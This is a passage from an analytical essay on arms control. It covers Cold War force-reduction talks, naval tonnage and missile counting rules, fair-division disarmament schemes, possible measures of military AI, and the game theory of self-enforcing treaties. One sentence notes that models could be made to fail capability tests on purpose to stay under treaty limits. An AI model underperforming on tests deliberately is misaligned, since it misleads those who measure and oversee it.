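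- The other countries would freeze their forces and then join in further cuts in 1977 and 1978, so that everyone ended up with the same percentage reduction.

Moscow's proposal kept the nuclear weapons in NATO's offer, including the exact number of aircraft, but matched them with limits on Soviet weapons of the same kind. Scowcroft saw that if American nuclear aircraft left in return for Soviet ones, Washington could no longer trade them for Soviet tanks. The first phase would remove about one Soviet division, plus some smaller units, instead of the three to five divisions that NATO wanted.

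Equal cuts in tanks would have slightly increased the Soviet side's advantage. By the Heritage Foundation's figures, the Pact had 15,500 tanks in the area and NATO had 6,000, a ratio of 2.58 to 1. If each side had removed 300, the ratio would have risen to 2.67 to 1.

Moscow conceded that the superpowers should go first and that the agreement need not cover every type of equipment. But it still wanted equal reductions, while NATO wanted the two sides to end up with equal forces.

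### The dispute over troop numbers

The Soviet position made sense if the two armies were already about equal, which Moscow said they were. In June 1976 the Pact said it had 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO's estimate was more than 150,000 higher.

How much compensation NATO should offer depended on whose count of Pact troops was used. NATO would have to cut 91,000 ground troops to reach the ceiling of 700,000. The Pact would have to cut 105,000 by its own count, which was not much more and would justify little compensation. By NATO's count, it would have to cut over 260,000. The Pact accepted the 700,000 ceiling in principle in June 1978, but only on condition that NATO accept the Pact's figures, and the talks remained stuck.

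Brady suggests that the two alliances may have been counting different people. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that ground forces normally do. To find the source of the gap, NATO wanted figures for each division, but the Pact suspected this was a way to learn how its forces were organised.

American estimates were not very stable either. In July 1973 the CIA found at least 70,000 more Soviet troops in the area than it had thought, more than twice the number of Americans Washington was offering to withdraw. Two of Kissinger's aides told him the data were "turning to jelly". Officials on both sides could have disagreed honestly about the numbers, though Moscow also had an obvious reason to report a low one.

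### The allies' worries

The warheads that the Pentagon could spare also reassured European governments. According to *NATO*, a chapter of the Defense Department's official history, the allies thought that threatening to use nuclear weapons early was the best way to prevent a war, and that preparing for a long conventional war would weaken this threat. Hartman and Stern expected them to look for any sign that Washington was separating its nuclear deterrent from Europe's defence. Kissinger also argued against offering 2,000 warheads because the allies would suspect a secret deal with Moscow. Schlesinger thought the allies were more relaxed, and pointed out that both of West Germany's main parties accepted some reduction.

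West Germany objected most strongly to separate ceilings for each country. Under a collective ceiling, German troops could replace Belgian or Dutch troops whose governments sent them home. National ceilings would prevent this and give Moscow a treaty right to object if the German army grew. Kissinger told Ford that even a cut of 1,000 Germans would matter, because it would put a ceiling on the rest.

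Option III therefore had greater drawbacks than the Pentagon's view of the warheads implied. An exchange between the United States and China would raise similar problems with Japan and South Korea, which depend on American forces but would not be parties to the deal.

### A thousand warheads for nothing

On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers decided to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe and to offer Moscow talks on limiting such missiles. They also endorsed an unconditional American decision to withdraw 1,000 warheads. Moscow rejected the talks three weeks later. The British defence secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that the United States would still withdraw the warheads (Hansard 1980).

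Eight days after the ministers' decision, NATO dropped all weapons from the first phase of its proposal in Vienna. It now asked the Soviet Union to withdraw 30,000 troops in return for the withdrawal of 13,000 Americans. The Pact called this a step backwards and had some justification, since NATO had withdrawn its only nuclear offer.

Moscow had made its own promise in October 1979, when Brezhnev announced that 1,000 tanks and up to 20,000 Soviet soldiers would leave East Germany within a year. Within ten weeks, each side had promised to remove some of what the other wanted gone, without making its promise depend on the other's. This avoided the argument over how many tanks a warhead was worth, but it was not a substitute for a treaty. Brezhnev was trying to dissuade NATO from deploying its new missiles, and NATO was replacing old nuclear weapons as well as removing them. Neither side accepted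 a ceiling, so either could have sent its weapons back.

The proposals at the Vienna talks kept getting smaller. By February 1986 NATO was asking the Soviet Union to withdraw only 11,500 troops in return for the withdrawal of 5,000 American troops, and a Western delegate was already talking about putting the talks on a "file-and-forget basis", according to the Los Angeles Times' *West Proposes Military Pullback for Central Europe*. The talks ended in February 1989 without an agreement.

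### The treaty of 1990

The two alliances began new talks a month later, and on 19 November 1990 their 22 members signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The Warsaw Pact then had roughly 33,000 tanks in that area and NATO about 25,000, so the Pact had to give up some 13,000 and NATO 5,000. Moscow received no nuclear concession in return, and this like-for-like limit required it to give up far more than the unlike exchange it had refused in 1976.

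The treaty solved several problems that had held up the earlier talks. It limited weapons, which are easier to count than soldiers. States had to destroy or convert most of their surplus weapons rather than just move them, and the area extended to the Urals, so Soviet tanks withdrawn to just east of Poland still counted. No country could hold more than about a third of the weapons in the area, which limited the German army without singling it out. Germany separately promised to keep no more than 370,000 troops.

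Soviet interests had also changed, and the timing suggests that this mattered more. In December 1988, three months before the new talks began, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. That was almost three times as many tanks as NATO had sought through Option III, and he did not ask NATO to remove any warheads in return. During 1989 the communist governments of eastern Europe fell, and early in 1990 Moscow agreed to remove all its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Moscow now had much less use for the tank armies that had helped keep those governments in power.

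The political scientist Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, offers a general explanation for such reversals. In this theory, a stronger state accepts a loss of relative power when it can no longer easily afford its lead, thinks the military balance is unstable and sees the wider political situation as fairly safe. Gorbachev's Soviet Union fit all three conditions much better than Brezhnev's did.

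Lippert tested the theory on 29 European agreements since 1918 and found that it predicted 23 of them correctly. The stronger side gave up relative power in only seven cases, so always predicting no change would have been right 22 times. The theory correctly identified four of those seven cases, which is better evidence for it than the overall score.

The treaty's design still affected what it achieved. Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet military moved tens of thousands of weapons beyond the Urals to avoid having to destroy them. This annoyed Western governments, but it also left the weapons well over 1,000 kilometres further from Germany than they would have been under the earlier proposals, which would have sent them to the western Soviet Union.

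Option III might also have done better if NATO had offered the warheads for the tank army alone, without asking Moscow to accept the common ceiling, which was Brezhnev's main complaint. The 1973 intelligence forecast gives some reason to think this could have worked. But Brezhnev was offering 300 tanks when NATO wanted 1,700, and a simpler package would not have made him value the other 1,400 any less. The design of the 1990 treaty also did not keep Russia in it once Moscow's interests changed again. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

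## How negotiators judge whether unlike limits are equal

In Vienna, NATO never found a number of warheads that Moscow would accept in exchange for a tank army. States with different kinds of forces often have this problem. *Arms Race*, an article in The Diplomat on East Asian navies, raises the question of what combination of submarines and DF-21s, a type of Chinese missile, equals one aircraft carrier. In the 1970s, many American politicians demanded *essential equivalence* with the Soviet Union, meaning strategic forces that were roughly equal overall. Negotiators then had to decide what to measure, and every measure they tried favored one side.

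### Simple counts

A count is easy to check and explain, but it treats different weapons as the same. The agreed figures for SALT II, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, show that the comparison depends heavily on what the two sides count.

| November 1978 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
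| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Missile launchers with MIRVs | 1,046 | 704 |

Moscow led by 220 in the total, but Washington led by 342 in launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. Both comparisons are correct. One way to resolve the conflict is to change the weapons so that a count is meaningful. *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay in *Time*, proposed that both countries move to single-warhead missiles, perhaps as few as 500 each, so that numerical limits would be simple and matter more.

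### Tonnage and the Pacific bases

Measuring by weight counts a large ship for more than a small one. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the total weight of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). It allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). For the three largest navies, the ratio was 5:5:3.

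Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage only in return for a freeze on Pacific bases, according to the historian William Braisted in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991). The United States could build no new fortifications in Guam, the Philippines or the Aleutians. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups. But Japan could still fortify its home islands, while an American fleet would have to cross the Pacific without strong bases on the way.

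This was close to an unlike exchange, with ships on one side and bases on the other. If the American fleet had lost 40 per cent of its fighting strength on the voyage, its 525,000 tons would have been equivalent to Japan's 315,000 on arrival. The treaty included no such estimate of the loss. The General Board, the senior officers who advised the US Navy, opposed any limit on bases, so the Americans disagreed among themselves about what the bases were worth.

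Negotiators also had to agree on how to measure tonnage. The treaty defined a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. It applied this definition to new ships and let existing ones keep their national measurements. In 1927 the British revealed that their capital ships came to about 604,000 tons by the standard method. According to Braisted, this made the real ratio closer to 6:5:3. Two years later a member of the British Parliament assumed that the standard method would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of older ships (Hansard 1929). The two statements may have relied on different records, but seven years after the treaty people still disagreed about whether the standard method raised or lowered the recorded tonnage.

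### A yardstick for cruisers

The next dispute was over cruisers. The Americans had few bases, so they wanted large, long-range ships with 8-inch guns. The British wanted many smaller cruisers with 6-inch guns to patrol their long trade routes. In 1929 American officials tried to compare the two types with a "yardstick" that adjusted a ship's tonnage for its age and guns.

Admiral Hilary Jones, the US navy's expert on arms limits, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one because it fired faster. He thought a cruiser kept 60 per cent of its value at the end of its 20-year life, while the General Board thought it kept 50 per cent. Multiplied together, these factors make a 20-year-old, 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns count as 5,760 tons with Jones's figure for age and 4,800 with the Board's. The Board called such factors subjective, and the Americans kept their values secret from the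 British. Papers Past's *Powers Navy Strength* reports that in December 1929 a British journalist used the yardstick to argue that Britain's navy was weaker than America's in everything except small cruisers.

The two governments reached agreement in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

| Cruiser tonnage | United States | Britain |
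|---|---|---|
| Guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 |
| Smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 |
| Total | 323,500 | 339,000 |

The treaty also contained an explicit exchange rate. For each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers that it gave up, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. Jones's gun factor alone would have justified only about 10,400 tons. If the United States made all three swaps, its cruiser total would be 338,998 tons, two tons below Britain's. The negotiators seem to have chosen the rate to make the totals equal, so it is a poor guide to what either kind of ship was worth in battle.

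### Throw-weight

For missiles, the closest measure to tonnage is *throw-weight*, the weight a missile can carry towards its target. Unlike a count of missiles, it indicates how many warheads each missile could hold. SALT II used it to settle an old argument over what made a missile "heavy". The American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* defines a heavy ICBM as one with a greater throw-weight or launch weight than the heaviest light ICBM already deployed. That was the Soviet SS-19, the missile that had caused the argument, so the definition left Moscow free to keep it.

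START I limited each side's total throw-weight to 3,600 tonnes. The historian John Maurer notes in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) that the Soviet Union had to cut its throw-weight by nearly half, while the United States was already below the limit. He argues that American negotiators often chose measures that sounded neutral but restrained Soviet strengths. Throw-weight did not account for accuracy, which was the greatest strength of American missiles.

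Accuracy matters a great deal against missile silos. By a standard approximation, a warhead's power to destroy a silo is proportional to

(explosive yield)^(2/3) ÷ (typical miss distance)²

A physical measure can fall a long way while the military effect stays the same or grows. For example, halving a weapon's miss distance helps as much as making its explosion eight times larger. This is one reason the total explosive power of the American stockpile could fall by 75 per cent between 1960 and 1983. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* attributes the decline more to military considerations such as better accuracy than to arms control.

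### Counting rules for bombers

Bombers are awkward to count because the same aircraft can carry one weapon or twenty. Negotiators dealt with this by using *counting rules*, which give each bomber a fixed count, however many weapons it carries. Here is how three treaties would have counted an American B-52 with 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

| Treaty | What the B-52 counted as |
|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | One delivery vehicle; no overall limit on warheads |
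| START I (1991) | One delivery vehicle and 10 warheads |
| New START (2010) | One delivery vehicle and one warhead |

SALT II limited cruise missiles to an average of 28 for each bomber that carried them. It allowed each country a combined total of 1,320 of these bombers and MIRVed missiles, of which no more than 1,200 could be MIRVed missiles. Each country could therefore have 120 such bombers, with up to 3,360 cruise missiles, before it had to give up any MIRVed missiles.

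START I counted warheads on bombers differently for the two countries, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty*. The first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads each, and the first 180 Soviet ones as 8. The treaty let these aircraft carry up to 20 and 16 missiles respectively, so at most 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet missiles went uncounted, which is nearly equal. But any other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried, which favoured the country with more bombers.

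There was a good argument for discounting bombers. They take hours to arrive, have to get past air defences and can turn back, so they are less useful than missiles for a surprise attack. The discount encouraged both sides to rely on them. Maurer points out that it also steered the competition towards the air, where the United States was stronger. Both explanations can be true, and Moscow could accept the discount because it made a surprise attack less likely, while seeing that it also favoured the United States.

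The main advantage of counting rules is that inspectors don't have to look inside every weapon. They are most useful when a weapon's exterior reveals little. No one can reliably judge a cruise missile's range, warhead or role from its appearance or test flights, according to Huisken's monograph on these missiles in SALT II. Negotiators spent years on cruise missiles and on whether the Soviet Backfire bomber counted as a heavy bomber (Federation of American Scientists).

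START I counted weapons by the worst case unless the owner made them visibly different. Any long-range air-launched cruise missile of a type first tested before 1989 counted as nuclear. A newer type was exempt only if it was non-nuclear and inspectors could distinguish it from nuclear types. A new type of ballistic missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had ever released in a test. Most new types also had a minimum count, which was the number of their lightest tested warheads that would fit within 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight, the weight it could carry. For example, if a missile could carry 4,000 kilograms and its lightest tested warhead weighed 300, five warheads would fit within the 1,600-kilogram limit, so it counted as carrying at least five even if its owner had tested it with one.

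### A common ceiling with freedom to mix

Negotiators can avoid some comparisons by setting one total and letting each side choose its own mix of weapons. SALT II allowed each country 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250. Based on the 1978 figures, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 to reach the lower limit, and the United States 34. Each could remove the ones it valued least.

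A shared ceiling on bombers and missiles sets an exchange rate of one bomber to one missile. It also lets a state concentrate on the weapons its rival fears most. SALT II therefore added lower ceilings for MIRVed missiles, and an even lower one for those based on land. The same argument had come up in the 1920s, when France wanted each navy to have a single total tonnage to use as it liked, while the Americans, British and Japanese defended separate limits for each class of ship. The more classes negotiators limit separately, the less freedom each state has to choose its own mix of weapons, and the closer negotiators come to comparing the forces weapon by weapon.

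### Estimates from war games

All these measures are proxies for what governments care about, which is how a war would go. Analysts can try to estimate this directly. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead independently has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. About 90 silos survive (0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000). If the chance is 50 per cent, about 250 survive. A disagreement about accuracy that neither side can settle in peacetime therefore changes the estimate of surviving silos by almost a factor of three.

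The result also depends on which war the analysts imagine. American admirals in the 1920s insisted that equal navies would not mean equal sea power, because Britain had bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert to cruisers. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010), an article comparing two arms races, argues that force standards ought to rest on war scenarios but are more often political. Its main example is the old British rule that the Royal Navy should match the next two largest navies combined. A government can use war games to decide what limits it would accept, but it can hardly share them with a rival, since they would reveal its war plans.

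### Letting the rival choose

Two children can share a cake fairly without agreeing on what makes a good slice. One cuts and the other chooses. As *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains, a cutter who makes two pieces of equal value to herself is sure of half by her own estimate, and the chooser is sure of at least half by his. In the 1980s Stephen Salter, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, proposed that the superpowers disarm this way. Spencer (1985), in *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries*, set out the steps:

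1. Each side lists all its nuclear weapons and gives each a share of its total military value, so that the scores add up to 100.
2. They agree on a small cut, such as 1 per cent.
3. Each side chooses which weapons the other must dismantle, up to that value.
4. Both sides score what remains and repeat the process.

The procedure works because the two sides value weapons differently. A country tends to value its own weapons that would survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, and to fear its rival's weapons that could strike first. Each side will therefore pick weapons that it fears but that the other side has given low scores.

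Take an invented case with three military AI systems and a much larger cut of 30 points.

| State A's system | A's score | Share of B's fear |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run air defence | 50 | 25% |
| AI tracking of mobile missiles | 30 | 60% |
| Drone swarm | 20 | 15% |

State B removes the tracking system from State A's list. A loses 30 per cent of its military value by its own estimate, and the threat B perceives from A falls by 60 per cent. Suppose A then removes a system from B's list that B rated at 30 points and that makes up half the threat A perceives from B. Each state keeps 70 per cent of its strength, while A faces 50 per cent of the original threat and B faces 40 per cent. Both can believe they are better off, and nobody had to decide whether A's 30 points equalled B's.

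A could lie to protect its tracking system, but the scores must add up to 100, so A can raise one score only by lowering another.

| A's declared scores | Air defence | Tracking | Swarm | B removes | A's true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 30 | 20 | Tracking | 30 |
| Crude lie | 30 | 50 | 20 | Air defence | 50 |
| Careful lie | 45 | 35 | 20 | Swarm | 20 |

The crude lie lets B remove A's best system for fewer points than it is worth. The careful lie rates each of the two larger systems at just over B's 30 points, so B can remove only the swarm, which reduces B's fear by only 15 per cent.

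Salter's small steps reduce this problem. If B could remove part of a system, it would answer the careful lie by removing 30/35 of the tracking system, and A would lose about 26 points instead of 20. Dividing weapons also guarantees that an honest owner loses exactly 30 per cent by its own scores and that, whatever the owner declares, the chooser removes at least 30 per cent of its fear. This second guarantee holds because the owner's scores and the chooser's fears each add up to 100, and the chooser takes the points that carry the most fear.

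A can still gain by lying if it knows what B fears. By scoring tracking at 50, air defence at 35 and the swarm at 15, A would keep tracking B's best choice but make B use more points to remove it. B would remove 60 per cent of it, and A would lose only 18 points by its true scores. *A Cryptographic Moving-Knife Cake-Cutting Protocol* (2012) describes the same weakness in a different procedure, where a player who knows the others' declarations raises its share from 5/12 to 1/2 by lying about its own. The chooser's guarantee still holds, but the flaw is serious because rival intelligence services spend much of their time learning what the other side fears.

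The Christian Science Monitor's *A fresh start* described the reverse scheme in 1984. Each side scores the other's weapons by how threatening they are, and the owner decides which to cut. In the example, A would have to remove 30 points of B's fear and would lose least by giving up half of its tracking system, a true loss of 15. Both schemes reduce the same system, but the side that chooses gets the better terms. The temptation to lie moves to the side that is afraid, which could exaggerate its fear of whatever its rival most wants to keep.

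A related method, Adjusted Winner, comes from Steven Brams and Alan Taylor. *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) notes that practitioners have used it, and that the parties need not agree on what is valuable. Each side spreads 100 points over the disputed items and wins those on which it bid more. The sides then transfer items, or parts of them, until their totals are equal. The method suits treaty terms better than weapons. Suppose state A bids 50 on inspections, 20 on the definition of a drone and 30 on how long the treaty lasts, while state B bids 20, 50 and 30. A decides the terms of inspections, B decides the definition, and they settle on a duration halfway between their positions. Each gets 65 of its 100 points. Governments that refuse to reveal scores might still rank the items, a case that Brams, Edelman and Fishburn studied in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2003).

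No government appears to have disarmed by any of these procedures. One difficulty is that weapons depend on each other. A missile defence is worth almost nothing without its radar, so a rival that removes a 10-point radar may destroy 60 points of value. Each side must also believe that the other's list is complete. Officers would argue over the scores, too. Peter Lewis, who extended Salter's scheme to many countries, saw this as an advantage, since a president can settle an argument among officers but not one with a foreign power.

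### Does AI have an equivalent of tonnage?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues against any binding agreement on the grounds that AI is hard to measure. In *AI Dialogue with China*, it says that counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, reveals little about what the model can do, and that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage".

R Street is right about parameters, but tonnage was not a natural unit of naval power either. Negotiators had to define it, exempt old ships, add a freeze on bases, and later let the United States swap cruisers at a rate that had little to do with fighting strength. Tonnage was useful because people could measure a ship and governments could accept what the measure left out. AI has several measures that are about as crude.

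A treaty could rate each type of chip by its speed and count every data centre at full capacity, whatever it was running, much as START I counted missiles by what they could carry. The total would be a poor measure of military effect, since the same chips can train a weather model or a targeting system. It would also go out of date faster than warship tonnage did, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability.

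Drones and sensors can be counted, but what they can do depends heavily on their software. A rule like the one for cruise missiles would help. If a state had ever tested a type of drone in an autonomous swarm, every drone of that type would count as autonomous unless inspectors could see that it differed from the ones tested.

Test scores come closest to measuring a model's ability directly, but they make poor treaty limits. A test that separates today's models may be too easy for next year's. A developer can train a model to do well on a particular test, and a government whose models must score below a limit could have them fail on purpose.

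Counting models would be nearly useless because an army can copy one good targeting program into every drone it owns, whereas a navy had to build each additional battleship. Limiting the hardware that runs the program makes more sense. A common ceiling on military compute would let each side divide its chips among intelligence, cyber operations and logistics without telling the other how, but it would also let a state put all its chips into the use its rival fears most.

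Salter's method also works poorly for software. A general-purpose model may serve dozens of military and civilian uses, so its owner would give it a score too high for the rival ever to remove it. The owner could list each use separately, but then the rival could not tell whether the owner had stopped a given use. The method would work best for drones, sensors and computing clusters, which a state can give up in parts. Salter's rule for new weapons would suit such a fast-changing field. A state could add a weapon if it declared a value for it, and its rival could then remove weapons of equal value from anywhere on that state's list, including the new one.

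R Street argues more convincingly that an AI programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that does not, a problem that a better unit would not solve. Its own history of the naval treaty supports separating this problem from the choice of unit. By its account, the system failed when Japan withdrew and built without limits, even though tonnage was still a good way to measure ships.

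### When a shared measure is still needed

As in the earlier example of linked limits, two states can trade without agreeing on how many drones equal a missile-tracking system, as long as each prefers the deal to no deal. Japan and the United States never agreed on how many tons of warships a Pacific base was worth, and negotiators seem to have set the London rate for cruisers after they struck the bargain. *To Arms Control or Not* offers some further support. It compares the Soviet-American nuclear competition, which produced many arms talks, with the Anglo-French naval rivalry of the nineteenth century, which produced none. The difference had much to do with how closely each arms race was tied to the rivals' wider diplomacy and little to do with standards for comparing forces. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that negotiators can start before they agree on what counts as equal.

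Negotiators do need a common measure *within* each limit. If State B promises to keep no more than 5,000 armed drones, both sides must agree on what a drone is and when it counts, or they will repeat the trouble over British tonnage. A government that worries about relative gains must also estimate its rival's gain, though it can do this privately. It may also need a simple comparison to show a public that expects equal numbers.

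Negotiators can hardly avoid setting an exchange rate between unlike limits when the terms have to change. Under the London treaty, a country that felt threatened by an outside power's shipbuilding could exceed its limits, and the others could then raise theirs in proportion. This rule was easy to apply because everyone counted in tons. If China accepted a limit on drones in return for a limit on American missile tracking, and then built 10 per cent more drones because of India, nobody could say how much more tracking would be proportionate. The two governments would have to agree on a rate in advance, renegotiate each time, or treat any increase as the end of the bargain.

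## What keeps each side from breaking its promise

Even if the United States and China agreed on what counts as equal, no court could make either of them keep the bargain. Each will keep its promise only while it expects to gain more from the deal than from cheating. Economists call a deal *self-enforcing* when every party expects this. An exchange of unlike limits is harder to make self-enforcing because the two states give up different things, and one may be much more tempted to cheat than the other.

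### When keeping the bargain pays

In the earlier example, State A loses 4 by limiting its missile tracking and gains 6 from State B's limit on drone swarms, while B loses 3 and gains 7. Suppose these are yearly figures and each state learns at the end of the year whether the other has cheated. Suppose also that any cheating ends the deal for good, a response economists call a *grim trigger*.

If A keeps its word, it gains 2 every year. If it secretly goes on tracking missiles, it gets 6 this year, because B is still limiting its swarms, and nothing afterwards. A's choice depends on its *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values the next year against the present one. With a discount factor of δ, a gain of 2 every year is worth 2 ÷ (1 − δ) today. A therefore complies if

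2 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 6, or δ ≥ 4/6 = 0.67

The same steps give a general rule. A state complies if

discount factor ≥ cost of its own limit ÷ benefit of its rival's limit

For B the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. At a discount factor of 0.5, B would keep the deal and A would break it, so B would be foolish to sign. The exchange needs a discount factor of at least 0.67, the threshold for A, which is the more tempted state.

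More even terms would make the exchange easier to sustain. If B accepted the stricter limit on swarms described earlier, each state would give up 4 and receive 7, for a gain of 3. The exchange would then hold at 0.57 or above.

Few governments value next year at only two-thirds of this one, so impatience alone is unlikely to put a state below the threshold of 0.67. But the discount factor also has to include the chance that the deal will still exist. Suppose A values next year at 0.9 of this year and sees a 30 per cent chance that an election, a crisis or a new technology will end the deal. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is below the threshold, so it cheats. With AI changing so fast, the risk that the deal will end probably matters more than impatience. The "year" in the example stands for the time a state needs to notice a violation and respond, which could be longer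 than a calendar year.

### How a second exchange can help

Suppose A and B are also discussing a second exchange. A would promise not to use AI to attack B's nuclear command network, and B would limit the underwater sensors that track A's submarines. A would give up 1 and gain 4, and B would give up 2 and gain 3.

| | A's cost and benefit | A's threshold | B's cost and benefit | B's threshold | Deal holds from |
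|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking for swarms | 4 and 6 | 0.67 | 3 and 7 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Cyberattacks for sensors | 1 and 4 | 0.25 | 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both in one deal | 5 and 10 | 0.50 | 5 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a discount factor of 0.6, a gain of 1 every year from next year onwards is worth 1.5 today. Both exchanges would then fail as separate agreements, but a single agreement that ended entirely after any breach would hold. A would save 4 by cheating on missile tracking and lose only 3 if the agreements were separate. Under the single agreement, A would save 5 by cheating on everything but lose 7.5. B, which is tempted to cheat only on the sensors, would also save 5 and lose 7.5.

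*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) works out this effect for companies that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) applies it to governments. When the threat of losing an agreement is more than enough to prevent cheating on one issue, governments can use the surplus, which Spagnolo calls "slack enforcing power", to protect another. In Spagnolo's basic model, the best arrangement is a single agreement that covers every issue.

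Bundling works in the table because A and B are tempted to break different exchanges. If A were equally tempted in both, bundling would not help. With two copies of the tracking and swarm exchange, A would give up 8 and gain 12, and the threshold would still be 0.67. Negotiators who want to strengthen a deal should therefore look for a second exchange that is especially good for the state with more reason to break the first.

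### How bundling can backfire

Linking a weak exchange to a strong one can make both fail. If the second exchange were easier, with each state giving up 1 and gaining 4, it would hold by itself at a discount factor of 0.25 or higher, but combined with the tracking and swarm exchange it would need 0.5. At 0.4, the easy exchange would survive alone but the bundle would not. A would want to cheat on tracking and, knowing that this would end both exchanges, would cheat on both promises from the start. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multigame contact and cooperation* that a casual reader of the theory could miss this danger.

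False alarms make the problem worse. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives an example with two markets in which companies cannot tell a rival's cheating from bad luck. The same arithmetic applies to two arms deals that each have a one-in-four chance of collapsing over a false alarm.

| | Both survive | One survives | Neither survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate deals | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
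| Linked deals | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

Linked deals survive or fail together, so, as Thomas puts it, "the middle ground is lost". On average, 1.5 of two separate deals would survive, compared with only 1.125 of two linked ones. States can't just ignore doubtful alarms, because a cheat could then pass off every violation as an accident. Thomas also found that companies can do better by not linking a market they observe perfectly to one with very frequent false alarms. A cap on drone numbers, which a rival can check fairly well, might likewise be safer if it did not depend on a promise about cyberattacks.

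A state may also gain more by cheating on two promises together than by cheating on each separately. Finding B's missiles is much more useful to A if A can also stop B from launching them. If the combination were worth an extra 5 to A in the year it cheated, A's threshold for the bundle would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 (10 ÷ 15), and bundling would achieve nothing.

Bundling does not create the temptation to break both promises at once, since A could break two separate agreements on the same day. Spagnolo argues that a government can reduce the temptation by giving the two issues to independent agencies that would not cheat together. A single agreement may do harm if it prevents this division. Dividing control works better for central banks than for armed forces, which answer to one leadership in both Washington and Beijing. It would be easier to choose limits that overlap. If A promised to give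 up two ways of tracking the same submarines, breaking the second promise would gain A little beyond what it gained from breaking the first, and in Spagnolo's model bundling such promises strengthens the deterrent against cheating.

### Laboratory evidence

Montez and colleagues tested the theory in two experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 436 students in Lausanne played two games in every round, choosing in each whether to cooperate or defect. If both players cooperated, they earned 135 points each, and if both defected, they earned 60 each. A player who defected alone earned 216 in the "hard" game and 144 in the "easy" one, and the other player earned 45 in either game.

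Some students played both games with the same partner, and others had a different partner in each. After three guaranteed rounds, a computer decided at random whether to continue. The probability of continuing, which served as the discount factor, was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 depending on the group. In theory, cooperation can last if this probability is at least 0.11 in the easy game and 0.52 in the hard one. If the partner is the same, 0.38 is enough for both games. At 0.5, therefore, only students with a single partner should have been able to sustain cooperation in the hard game.

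Having a single partner did not raise average cooperation at any of the three probabilities. The students still linked the two games. After a partner defected in one game, students with a single partner were more likely than those with two to retaliate in both, but also more likely to forgive entirely.

The second experiment used 128 new students and only the probability of 0.5. The students played the hard game first and learned the result before playing the easy one. A player who cheated in the hard game could now suffer for it in the same round, which lowers the theoretical threshold for cooperation in both games to 0.06. Students with a single partner cooperated in the hard game 59 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the first experiment. But average cooperation across both games was 60 per cent with one partner and 57 per cent with two, a difference that could easily be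 due to chance.

| Rounds with a probability of 0.5 | Cooperation in both games | In one game | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games at the same time, one partner | 24% | 18% | 58% |
| Games at the same time, two partners | 14% | 33% | 53% |
| Hard game first, one partner | 41% | 10% | 49% |
| Hard game first, two partners | 23% | 37% | 40% |

Linking the games made both full cooperation and total failure more common. In theory, the threat of losing cooperation in both games should prevent cheating, so nobody ever has to carry it out. The students cheated anyway, and then lost even the cooperation that should have been easy.

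In a later experiment, *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, the same team (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2025) replaced one of the games with a *stag hunt*, in which a player does best by cooperating as long as the partner does too. The results were more discouraging, as playing both games with the same person lowered earnings. Many players punished cheating only in the game where it happened, which did not deter it, and occasional punishment across games disrupted play in both.

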